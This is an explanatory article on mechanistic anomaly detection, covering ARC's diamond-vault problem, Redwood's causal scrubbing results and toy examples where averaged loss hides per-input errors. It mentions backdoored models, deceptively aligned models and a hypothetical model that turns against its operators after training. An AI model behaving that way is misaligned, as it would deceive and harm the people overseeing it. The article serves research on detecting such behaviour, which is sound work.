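# Per-Input Explanation Failure as a Mechanistic Anomaly Signal

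## What it means for an explanation to fail on one input

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of noticing when a neural network produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the input and output both look ordinary. It starts from trusted data, which are inputs on which the model's operators know, or at least assume, that it behaves as intended and for the intended reasons. A mechanistic anomaly is an input whose output comes from a different internal process than the outputs on trusted data. One proposal for finding such inputs is to explain the model's behaviour on trusted data, check the explanation, and raise an alarm for any input where it fails.

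The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Paul Christiano used it to introduce the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model represents internally but does not report. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will record over the next hour. The model may predict images of a diamond in its place because the diamond will be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The predicted images can be identical in both cases, so examining them more closely does not help distinguish the two.

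Christiano treats the images as something that needs explaining. When a diamond appears on camera, millions of pixels form a specific pattern that is consistent across several viewing angles and steady over time. Something about the model's weights and the inputs it receives produces that pattern. Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up photons reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the images stay just as steady, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms have changed. Christiano extends this to a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. The arrangement is then the same in both frames, but not for the usual reason. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement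 unchanged.

The method finds the normal reason for a model's behaviour on trusted data, then checks whether that reason still accounts for the output on each new input. Its main appeal is that nobody has to know in advance what tampering looks like. People don't have to understand the explanation either. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* uses this point to distinguish the task from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into something people can follow. An "explanation" here is a precise claim about which parts of the model, carrying which information, produce a behaviour, so a computer can check it without anyone reading it.

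Christiano also gives the problem a more abstract form. Let $f$ be a function that takes an input and returns a number: the model composed with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let $D$ be the trusted dataset, on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}_D[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the quantity to account for is

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f],$$

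and the question is how much of it the normal reasons capture, meaning the reasons that explain why $f$ goes up and down on $D$. To put invented numbers on it: if $f$ averages 2 on trusted data and equals 7 on the new input, there are 5 points to explain. If the familiar mechanisms supply 4.8 of them, the input is extreme but normal. If they supply 0.5, most of the output came from somewhere else.

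The formula is incomplete because a network is not a sum of separate causes, so "supply 4.8 of them" has no obvious meaning without a definition. Christiano judges the input by the least favourable explanation that still fits the trusted data.

A normal reason for a model's behavior can also be that something stays constant. Xu discussed a case of this in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Imagine a model that checks the date every day and turns against its operators from day 50, after a training period that ended on day 40. The check gives the same result throughout training, so any argument for why the model behaved well in that period has to include the step "this check always comes out the same way". On day 50 that step is false, and a detector should flag the input without having to predict what the model will do.

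### Unusual mechanisms, unusual inputs, unusual outputs

Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler than mechanistic anomaly detection. Xu gives the example of a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The factory only needs to know that the typical widget is good, so it doesn't have to define a bad one. An engineer could apply the same method to a neural network's inputs or outputs, but it would flag the wrong cases.

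A model that has learned to add might receive two numbers larger than any in its training data and add them with the same algorithm as before. The input and the answer are both outliers, but Xu would not want the detector to flag this case, because the process has not changed.

The opposite mismatch, where an unusual mechanism produces an ordinary output, is more worrying. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can label a picture "aeroplane" either because it has the features of an aeroplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained the model to react to. The label is the same in both cases, so checking the output can't distinguish them.

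ARC lists cases in which the mechanism is unusual but, unlike a checkerboard in a photograph, nothing on the surface looks odd. Suppose a language model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and on all the trusted data it answers "yes" because it represents the first as true. On a new question, it answers "yes" because it represents the second as true. The question and answer are ordinary, and the answer may well be correct, but the mechanism is new. The change is also harmless in this example. A mechanistic anomaly is a departure from the model's usual process, and someone still has to investigate whether anything is wrong.

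### Measuring a failure

Testing an explanation involves the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A computational graph represents this computation as nodes, which each perform a step, and edges, which show where each node's result goes. An explanation of a behaviour consists of a set of nodes, a description of the information they carry, and the claim that all other nodes are irrelevant to the behaviour. The behaviour is usually low loss, where loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an input. Researchers mostly report the average loss over a dataset.

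To test whether a part is irrelevant, researchers ablate it by overwriting its activation, then check whether the output gets worse. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another, randomly chosen input, called the donor input.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues for resampling because calling a part of the network irrelevant rarely means that the network doesn't use it at all. Later steps may depend on the part's activations staying within their usual range, and would break if someone set them to zero or to a huge number. The claim to test is that the part carries no information about this particular input that matters for the behaviour. Resampling tests that claim and little else, because an activation from a donor input has the usual statistical properties but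 no connection to the input at hand. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation permits and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

A detector turns such measurements into a score for each input and flags the inputs that score above some threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. The AUROC, a common summary that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the AUROC to compare detectors.

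AUROC overstates the usefulness of a detector that has to run on a lot of traffic. Suppose 1% of normal inputs score above every anomaly and the other 99% score below every anomaly. The AUROC is 0.99, but a threshold low enough to catch even one anomaly also flags that 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in every million normal inputs.

Calculating either number requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, which is why so much of the experimental work uses backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In ARC's version, a model learns a task on a clean dataset and learns to output large numbers on a separate backdoor dataset. The detector then receives an input on which the output is large and has to determine whether the backdoor is the cause. Whoever planted the backdoor always knows the right answer. Christiano expects this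 task to be far easier than inspecting a model for hidden backdoors without ever seeing a trigger, because the detector is given the input that sets off the backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues add that researchers have to use planted behaviour because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. But Christiano calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinction between a safe diamond and a doctored camera feed, and suggests practising on distinctions that models learn by themselves, such as whether a character in a story screams from fear or from excitement. In a deceptive model, honest and dishonest behaviour might use the same parts of the network and differ only in what drives them. A detector that does well on backdoors has separated two mechanisms that someone deliberately trained in separately, which may be easier.

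### Where the idea comes from

ARC's preferred notion of explanation is the heuristic argument about a computation. Heuristic arguments are weaker than proofs because further considerations can overturn them. ARC had no finished definition in 2022, and it named causal scrubbing as another plausible candidate but warned that the two would probably run into similar difficulties.

Redwood Research had similar uses in mind. It says much of its interest came from applications in which a procedure manipulates explanations that no human or AI has to understand. For example, it suggests an automated search for an explanation of why a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong model take similar actions. The structure of that explanation might reveal whether the strong model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only while doing so serves some other goal.

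The version closest to a working detector comes from Alek Westover, whom the research training programme MATS lists as a member of technical staff at Redwood. Westover's notes describe "downgrading" a network, which means removing parts until it is much simpler but still performs reasonably well on average. The simplified network should then predict the original's loss well on most inputs. If the original achieves a low loss on some input and the simplified network does not predict it, then something in the discarded parts was responsible for the low loss, and the input is flagged. Westover counts both causal scrubbing and ARC's heuristic estimates as ways of downgrading, but also raises an objection to the whole scheme, which is that some functions have no simpler version. For example, a random decision tree shrunk by any useful amount no longer predicts the original.

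Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, raised a blunter objection in a later comment on the Redwood post. He wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, that interpretability research was not going to produce one, and that Redwood should never have tried. He advised researchers who work with model internals to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks, such as detecting tampered measurements, which is another name for the diamond problem. An alarm might still work with a partial explanation, provided that the gaps show up mostly on anomalous inputs. But a partial explanation also leaves some normal behaviour unexplained, and that behaviour would trigger false alarms.

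ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift towards the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random samples, and a 2026 ARC research overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. ARC's work still centres on the search for explanations. Christiano, who has returned as executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviours they explain, and he puts the chance of this below 50%.

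When an explanation does well on trusted data, causal scrubbing establishes only an average, the expected behaviour over the whole dataset with donor inputs drawn at random. Anomaly detection requires a decision about a single input, and an explanation with a good average can still perform poorly on any given input in the dataset.

The test also has to avoid false alarms. Xu told Filan that with a million trusted examples, and new inputs from the same distribution, the false-positive rate should be about one in a million, since anything more frequent would already have appeared. But that limit applies to each kind of novelty separately, so a thousand harmless kinds, each that rare, would add up to one input in a thousand. If the distribution shifts, the limit no longer holds. Xu acknowledged that the reasoning that flags the day-50 model would also flag a harmless model whose training data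 all predates 2023 when it encounters a date in 2024. The proposal therefore depends on how a score that averages over a dataset can become a test of one input, and on how many false alarms that test raises.

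## A parenthesis checker: validating an explanation by causal scrubbing

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a network small enough to study by hand. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with three layers and two attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that copies information from some positions in the input to others. The network reads strings of up to 40 parentheses and classifies them as balanced, like `(()())`, or unbalanced, like `())(`. It classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

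A string is balanced if it contains as many opening parentheses as closing ones and its nesting depth never drops below zero. The string `)(` passes the count test but fails the depth test. From earlier informal study, the researchers believed that the network runs the two tests in separate heads and then combines the results. They used causal scrubbing to measure how much of the network's performance this account explains.

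### Two graphs and a map

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, build an explanation from three parts:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the model. It includes the calculation of the loss, and it must give the same result as the model on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is an interpretation graph, usually much smaller, whose nodes compute features that a person can name, such as whether a string starts with an opening parenthesis.
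- $c$ is a map from $I$ to $G$. It sends each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$, and wherever $I$ has an edge between two nodes, $G$ must have one between the corresponding nodes.

Under the explanation, any node of $G$ that the map doesn't reach is irrelevant to the behaviour.

The map only pairs up nodes and has no rule for turning "starts with an opening parenthesis" into a particular activation, so there is no predicted activation to compare with the real one. The explanation does imply that some inputs are interchangeable. If a node of $I$ has the same value on two inputs, swapping the matching activations in $G$ should not make $G$ perform worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker claim than saying the activation represents the feature, and that a wrong explanation can sometimes pass the test.

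A toy model illustrates the swaps. It takes three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D, which produces the answer. According to the explanation, A computes whether $z_1$ is greater than 3, B computes whether $z_2$ is greater than 3, and D computes whether at least one of these is true, while C and $z_3$ are irrelevant.

The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the explanation permits replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. It doesn't permit the same swap at B, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input. It permits a swap at D, because both inputs have at least one number above 3. Swapping D's activation replaces everything that led up to it, including B, but the explanation implies that the difference at B no longer matters at D.

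Irrelevant parts need no such agreement, so their values can come from any input. These are C's activation, the values of $z_2$ and $z_3$ that enter A, and the values of $z_1$ and $z_3$ that enter B. To make all these swaps possible at once, causal scrubbing rewrites the graph as a tree with a separate copy of the input for each path to the output, so that A can run on one donor input while B runs on another.

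### Choosing the donors

The algorithm makes every kind of swap that the explanation permits, in a single pass from the output back to the input:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will determine the loss.
2. Find the nodes that feed into the output. For each one that the explanation treats as important, draw a random donor input that gives the corresponding node of $I$ the same value as the reference input does.
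3. Treat each donor as the new reference for its part of the graph, and repeat the previous step for the nodes that feed into that part.
4. Wherever irrelevant nodes feed into an important one, draw one donor without any restriction and take all their activations from it.
5. Run the network forwards on this mixture and record the loss. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

As an invented example, suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". The donor for D needs at least one of its first two numbers to be above 3, and we draw (1, 9, 2). The donor for A must agree with (1, 9, 2) rather than with the reference, so its first number has to be 3 or less, and we draw (2, 8, 5). The donor for B needs a second number above 3, and we draw (7, 4, 0). C runs on (0, 1, 6). The network therefore computes A from a first number of 2 and B from a second number of 4, with random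 values everywhere else. If the explanation is right, D still signals that one of the first two numbers is above 3, and the loss stays low.

By this point, only the label of the reference input (5, 6, 7) remains in the network. An alarm built on this procedure would test an input using a computation that keeps only the features named in the interpretation graph.

Redwood Research proves that, across the whole dataset, the donors at each node of $I$ have the same distribution as the data. If we group inputs by their value at a node, draw an input at random, and replace it with a random member of its group, the replacement has the same distribution as the original draw, because every group keeps its share of the draws and every member of a group is equally likely. The same argument applies at the next node. The parts of the network therefore receive ordinary activations, and scrubbing removes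 only the correlations between them that the explanation leaves out. This guarantee does not hold for a single reference input, because all of its donors at a node come from one group.

### Why not zero or the mean?

Besides keeping activations within their usual range, resampling avoids three ways in which, according to Redwood Research, zero and mean ablation can mislead.

The average of many activations may be a value the network never produces. For example, if a module's activations formed a ring, their mean would lie in the empty middle.

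Training doesn't constrain what a network does at such a value, so the score can get better or worse. Suppose a network that predicts quantities happens to give larger answers when one irrelevant module's output is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then worsen the score on data where the network already guesses too high, making the module look important, and improve it on data where the network guesses too low.

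Ablation can also trigger a backup. Suppose a network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but because modules were randomly switched off during training, it has learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. Setting M2's activation to zero turns on M3, so performance barely drops and M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input leaves M3 off and gives the network misleading information, so performance falls, correctly showing that the network relies on M2.

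The choice makes a large difference in a real language model. Alexandre Variengien helped find a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit preserves 87% of the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. When Variengien tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, it preserved 50%, and a more detailed version of the explanation preserved only 22%. Resampling accounts for part of the gap. Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it tests individual paths between heads, whereas the original test left whole heads intact.

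The results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the average of 50%, and 64 points around the average of 22%. In the unscrubbed model, the standard deviation was only around 30% of the mean. Some of the extra variation may be due to chance in the choice of donors, but Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model. If so, a single explanation fits some normal sentences much better than others.

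Researchers have not settled on a replacement value. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes optimal ablation, a newer method by Li and Janson that uses whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest loss. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) says causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to the mean. It also warns that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference data, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

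### Loss recovered

To compare explanations, the researchers convert the average loss after scrubbing into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%.$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's ordinary loss. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss after the correct labels are randomly shuffled, so that each output is scored against another input's label. Shuffling corresponds to the empty explanation, under which the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes particular guesses with particular levels of confidence.

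The parenthesis checker's original loss is 0.0003 and its shuffled loss is 4.30. The shuffled loss is so high because the network is almost certain of every answer, including the 39% that are wrong after shuffling. Each wrong answer has a loss of about 11, which means the network gave the correct answer a probability of around 1 in 60,000.

The percentage can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and Redwood Research calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction". It is useful only for comparing losses. The researchers also considered comparing the full distribution of results before and after scrubbing, but decided against it because they would then have to explain noise. Even a network with random weights produces a particular output on each input, and an explanation would have to account for every one. Researchers can ignore this noise when they average over inputs, but not when an alarm checks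 each input separately, because unexplained noise on a normal input then looks like a failure of the explanation.

### What the checker scored

Each head's name gives its layer and position, both counted from zero. In Redwood's simplest explanation, three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 computes whether the nesting depth, counted from right to left, stays within bounds. All other direct contributions to the output are irrelevant in this explanation.

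A more specific version of the explanation adds that head 0.0 computes the proportion of parentheses that are open, and that heads 1.0 and 2.0 read this proportion from the first position in the string. Another version adds that head 2.1 relies on a separate depth check at each position. Redwood Research tested these additions one at a time and then together. In the table, the percentage for the constant guess comes from putting its loss into the formula above.

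| Explanation | Average loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads and their tests | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same three heads, plus the inputs to head 2.1 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess: 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

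The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, since every added claim permits more swaps. The full explanation combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, and 42 of them feed head 2.1. This raises the loss on balanced strings, because one donor with a trace of imbalance that the explanation doesn't cover is enough to make head 2.1 signal "unbalanced", and with dozens of donors there usually is one. An early version of the claim about head 2.1 recovered 77%, with an average loss of 0.97 overall but 3.61 on balanced strings. All of these strings were normal inputs that the real network handles almost perfectly.

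The researchers raised this version's score to 84% by correcting their assumption that head 0.0 attends only to the current position and everything after it. The head also attends somewhat to earlier positions, and accounting for this brought the depth check closer to what the network computes.

Other mistakes can be harder to see. The researchers believed from their earlier study that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. An explanation without this check recovered 88%, and adding it raised the score to 93%. They pointed out that someone with only the first result would not have known that anything was missing. The test gives the same result on most strings with or without the check, so donors chosen without it were usually acceptable anyway.

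The score can also rise without the explanation getting better. Starting from the 77% version, the researchers split the information at each position into several components and gave each its own donor. This made the explanation more specific, which should have lowered the score, but it rose to 84% because mixing several donors diluted the stray signs of imbalance that had been lowering it. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate and proposed letting an adversary demand any stricter test that the explanation allows, such as taking all the components from the same donor, which would bring the score back to 77%. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a related problem, in which lower loss on some inputs cancels higher loss on others, so a wrong explanation recovers the full loss.

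### Worse than a constant guess

After publishing these results, the researchers acknowledged an awkward comparison. Of the strings in the dataset, 26% are balanced. A program that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

The network's loss under the most specific explanation is 1.22, more than twice the loss of a constant guess that ignores the string. (The researchers' note lists this explanation's score as 80% in one place and 72% in another. The formula gives 72% for a loss of 1.22.) The constant guess would recover about 87% of the loss, so the explanation that recovered 84% also does worse than the constant guess.

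The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remains as confident as the original, so its loss is high whenever the swaps lead it to a wrong answer. A constant guess avoids such large losses. The researchers expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence, with a simple formula fitted to the data, would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, but they didn't report testing this. The accuracy figures support their expectation. The scrubbed network's outputs still carry information about the strings, since it is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

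Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that there was nothing wrong with evaluating models this way, but that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

For an alarm, the source of the loss matters more than the comparison itself. When a high average loss comes from occasional confident errors, the scrubbed output contradicts the real one on some normal strings. The scrubbed output is 82% accurate and the original network is nearly always right, so the two disagree in roughly 18% of runs.

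### Induction heads

Redwood's other test case was a two-layer, attention-only language model. It contains induction heads, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, suppose the name "Dursley" appears once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley".

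In the standard account, induction takes two steps. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token (a word or piece of a word) just before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The induction head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to copy from, and the values carry what it copies. In this account, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens, and its keys depend only on the head that marks the previous token.

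*Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* tests each claim separately. Scrubbing the values recovers 90% of the loss, the keys 79% and the queries 51%. When the researchers scrubbed all three together, only 35% was left. They then revised the account in stages:

- They let the induction heads use information from all the first-layer heads, but only through those heads' typical attention to the current and previous tokens. This recovered 62%.
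- They let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one. This recovered 76%.
- They stopped scrubbing the previous-token head and three others that attend to copies of the current token. This recovered 91%, at the cost of saying less about how those heads work.
- They restored the scrubbing but treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, with the remaining difference irrelevant. This more specific explanation recovered 86%.

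These percentages use a different scale from those for the parenthesis checker. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text, 0.213, and 100% is the model's own loss, 0.160. The difference is 0.053, and other parts of the model keep working throughout. An explanation that recovers 86% of this difference accounts for most of what the induction heads contribute on text where the researchers expected induction to help, but it explains little about the rest of the model.

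### What does 72% mean?

A few months after the results came out, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the project was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. In Redwood Research's comment thread, he said he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored about 95%. The lower scores suggested that the explanations were partly correct, and he didn't know how useful a partly correct explanation was. He found it plausible that they were already good enough to use in AI alignment, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful.

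Shlegeris suggested using loss recovered to search for explanations, but judging the explanations by what people can do with them. One of his examples was whether an explanation can distinguish between different mechanisms that a model uses, which is what an anomaly detector has to do. He compared this to language models, which learn by predicting text but are mostly judged by whether they give sensible answers. On this view, a score of 72% doesn't establish how well an explanation would work in an anomaly detector, which has to be measured separately.

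In the later comment where he dismissed the search for very faithful explanations, Shlegeris still considered loss recovered the most reasonable measure available. It gives one number for a whole explanation, and he saw no simpler way to get that number than making all the swaps at once. But he now described the project's main contribution as its negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He thought so few people had built on the method because it is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and most interpretability researchers don't concentrate on checking whether their explanations are faithful.

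Lawrence Chan, the first author, agreed that low scores had discouraged people but thought Shlegeris understated the follow-up work. Chan had written a separate implementation to test explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (clock-face addition), and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. These examples support the method, but they all involve toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's doubts about large ones.

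More recent papers tend to describe causal scrubbing or borrow its resampling step, and new explanations with a published score are hard to find. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), for example, presents it as a way to check networks used in medical statistics. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the simpler method of zeroing one head at a time in GPT-2 small. It concludes that the resulting drop in performance means little without matched controls, such as ablating random heads from the same layer, on data not used to choose the head.

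It is also unclear how far Shlegeris's pessimism applies to anomaly detectors. Thomas Kwa asked in the same thread whether it extended to sparse circuits without labels, which identify the parts of a model that do a task but don't describe what those parts compute. Another commenter took Shlegeris to mean explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong view on unlabelled circuits because their prospects would depend on the architecture and on how sparse they had to be. An anomaly detector could use an unlabelled circuit because nobody would have to understand it.

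## Toy models in which a perfect average hides errors on every input

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses two toy models, small enough to check by hand, to demonstrate cancellation, in which lower loss on some inputs hides higher loss on others.

### The wrong bit

The first model receives two bits, and the four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally common. The correct label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model ignores the second bit and returns the first. Its loss is the distance between its answer and the label, which is 0 on two inputs and 1 on the other two.

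Now suppose a researcher claims that the model returns the second bit. Under this false explanation the first bit is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing can use any donor input with the same second bit. For the input 00, the possible donors are 00 and 10. The model returns 0 on 00 and 1 on 10, so the scrubbed output is right half the time. The same is true for the other three inputs.

| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's loss | Expected scrubbed loss | Change |
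|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The expected loss is wrong by 0.5 on every input, but the average is exactly right, and *Practical Pitfalls* reports the loss recovered as 100%. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the model does no better than chance and shuffling the labels also produces a loss of 0.5.) Under the true explanation, every donor would have the same first bit as the original input, so no output would change and the last column would be all zeros.

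### A sum that is always 2 too high

The second model does much better than chance, so the formula works normally. Each input is three digits from 0 to 9 followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four numbers. The model adds the four numbers correctly and then adds 2, so its error is 2 on every input. The false explanation is that the model adds only the first three numbers and that the last is irrelevant.

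For the input 4, 9, 6, 1, the correct sum is 20, but the model returns 22. Scrubbing replaces the last number with one from a random donor. If the replacement is also 1, the model still returns 22. If it is −1, the model returns 20, which happens to be correct. The expected error on this input therefore falls from 2 to 1.

For the input 4, 9, 6, −1, the correct sum is 18 and the model returns 20. A donor ending in −1 leaves the error at 2, but a donor ending in 1 raises the output to 22 and the error to 4, so the expected error on this input is 3. Half the inputs end in −1 and half in 1, and the average error across all inputs is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an error of 6, and the loss recovered is exactly 100%.

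Both examples depend on the model making mistakes. If its loss is zero on every input, swaps can't lower the loss on some inputs to offset increases on others. *Practical Pitfalls* also tests 24 explanations of a model that adds four digits without error, and each explanation gives a different order of addition. The average works well here, because explanations equivalent to the true order have zero loss and the loss grows as more steps are wrong.

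A false explanation can make the scrubbed model look better than the real one. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero. The model's best policy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" in hard mode.

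The false explanation is that the model knows the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing then replaces a hard question with a donor that has the same answer under the explanation. Half of these donors are easy questions on which the model happens to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model answers hard questions correctly half the time and otherwise declines to answer. Its expected score rises from 0 to 5 on hard questions and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on easy ones, where half the donors are hard questions on which the model declines to answer. If the two modes are equally common, the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, because the donors for hard questions were chosen using correct answers that the model does not know.

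### Subtracting before averaging

Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on input $x$, and $L_s(x)$ its expected loss on that input after scrubbing. There are two ways to compare them over a dataset:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[L_s(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[L(x)]\,\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\big|L_s(x) - L(x)\big|\,\Big].$$

The expression on the left averages the losses and then subtracts, which gives zero for both the XOR model and the sum. The expression on the right detects the errors because it subtracts on each input and then averages the sizes of the differences, which gives 0.5 for the XOR model and 1 for the sum.

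Cancellation can also happen within a single input. If one donor raises the loss from 2 to 3 and another lowers it to 1, the average over donors is still 2. Taking the difference for each donor before averaging is safer. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested a measure of this kind, and thought that opposing causes could still cancel within one example, but less often.

Another option is to use the worst donor that the explanation allows. This would raise the average loss from 0.5 to 1 in the XOR model and from 2 to 3 in the sum, which would expose both false explanations. *Practical Pitfalls* acknowledges that this would avoid its main examples of cancellation, but says a maximum would probably be less smooth than an average and less informative about how wrong an explanation is. It recommends looking at the loss on individual samples, and adds that researchers at Redwood said they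 had begun to do the same.

### Comparing outputs instead of losses

A model's output can change while its loss stays the same. In the comments on Redwood Research's appendix, a reader described a network that has learned to approximate $\sin(x)$. An explanation of the network is tested on unusual data where every label is 0, and the scrubbed network computes $\cos(x)$. Sine and cosine have the same average squared error on this data over a full cycle, so the explanation recovers all of the loss even though the function is very different. Comparing losses at each $x$ would detect this change, but it would miss a change to $-\sin(x)$, which has the same squared error as $\sin(x)$ at every point.

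The reader proposed comparing the scrubbed output with the model's real output on the same input. This also works without labels, which an alarm often lacks. For example, when the model predicts that the diamond will still be in the vault, nobody yet knows whether the prediction is true.

One of the Redwood authors replied that matching outputs would let fewer false explanations through but would not solve the problem. Suppose a network computes

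$$\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x),$$

where two parts produce the behaviour and a third inhibits it. An explanation that includes only one of the positive parts matches the output perfectly and misses the other two. Scrubbing doesn't necessarily expose the omission. If both of the missing parts take their values from the same donor, they cancel there as well.

Chan and colleagues give a similar example with an induction head that adds 10 to a token's score, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The last two contributions cancel, so the induction head appears to account for the total of 10. Chan and colleagues expected such exact cancellation to be rare, although it could happen if researchers kept adding helpful parts to an explanation until the total matched.

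An alarm could tolerate this kind of gap better than someone trying to understand the network could. If the inhibition stops working on a new input, the network outputs $2\sin(x)$ while the incomplete explanation still gives $\sin(x)$, and the alarm flags the input because the two differ.

The Redwood author also objected that researchers rarely care about distance from the original output, and that an explanation judged by that distance has to account for noise.

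### Noise on the wrong inputs

Redwood's concern about noise goes beyond networks with random weights. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied toy models that have more features to represent than neurons to represent them with. In the smallest version, which Redwood Research uses to illustrate causal scrubbing, a single neuron handles two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer $y$ and the model's answer $\tilde{y}$ are

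$$y = a x_1^2 + b x_2^2, \qquad \tilde{y} = (c x_1 + d x_2)^2 + e.$$

The task fixes $a$ and $b$, and training chooses $c$, $d$ and $e$ to minimise the squared error. Expanding the model's answer gives

$$\tilde{y} = c^2 x_1^2 + d^2 x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1 x_2 + e.$$

The squared terms do the task. The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference, an error that arises because both features pass through the same neuron. If the features are usually zero, they are rarely both nonzero, and the model does better by representing both, despite the interference, than by ignoring one.

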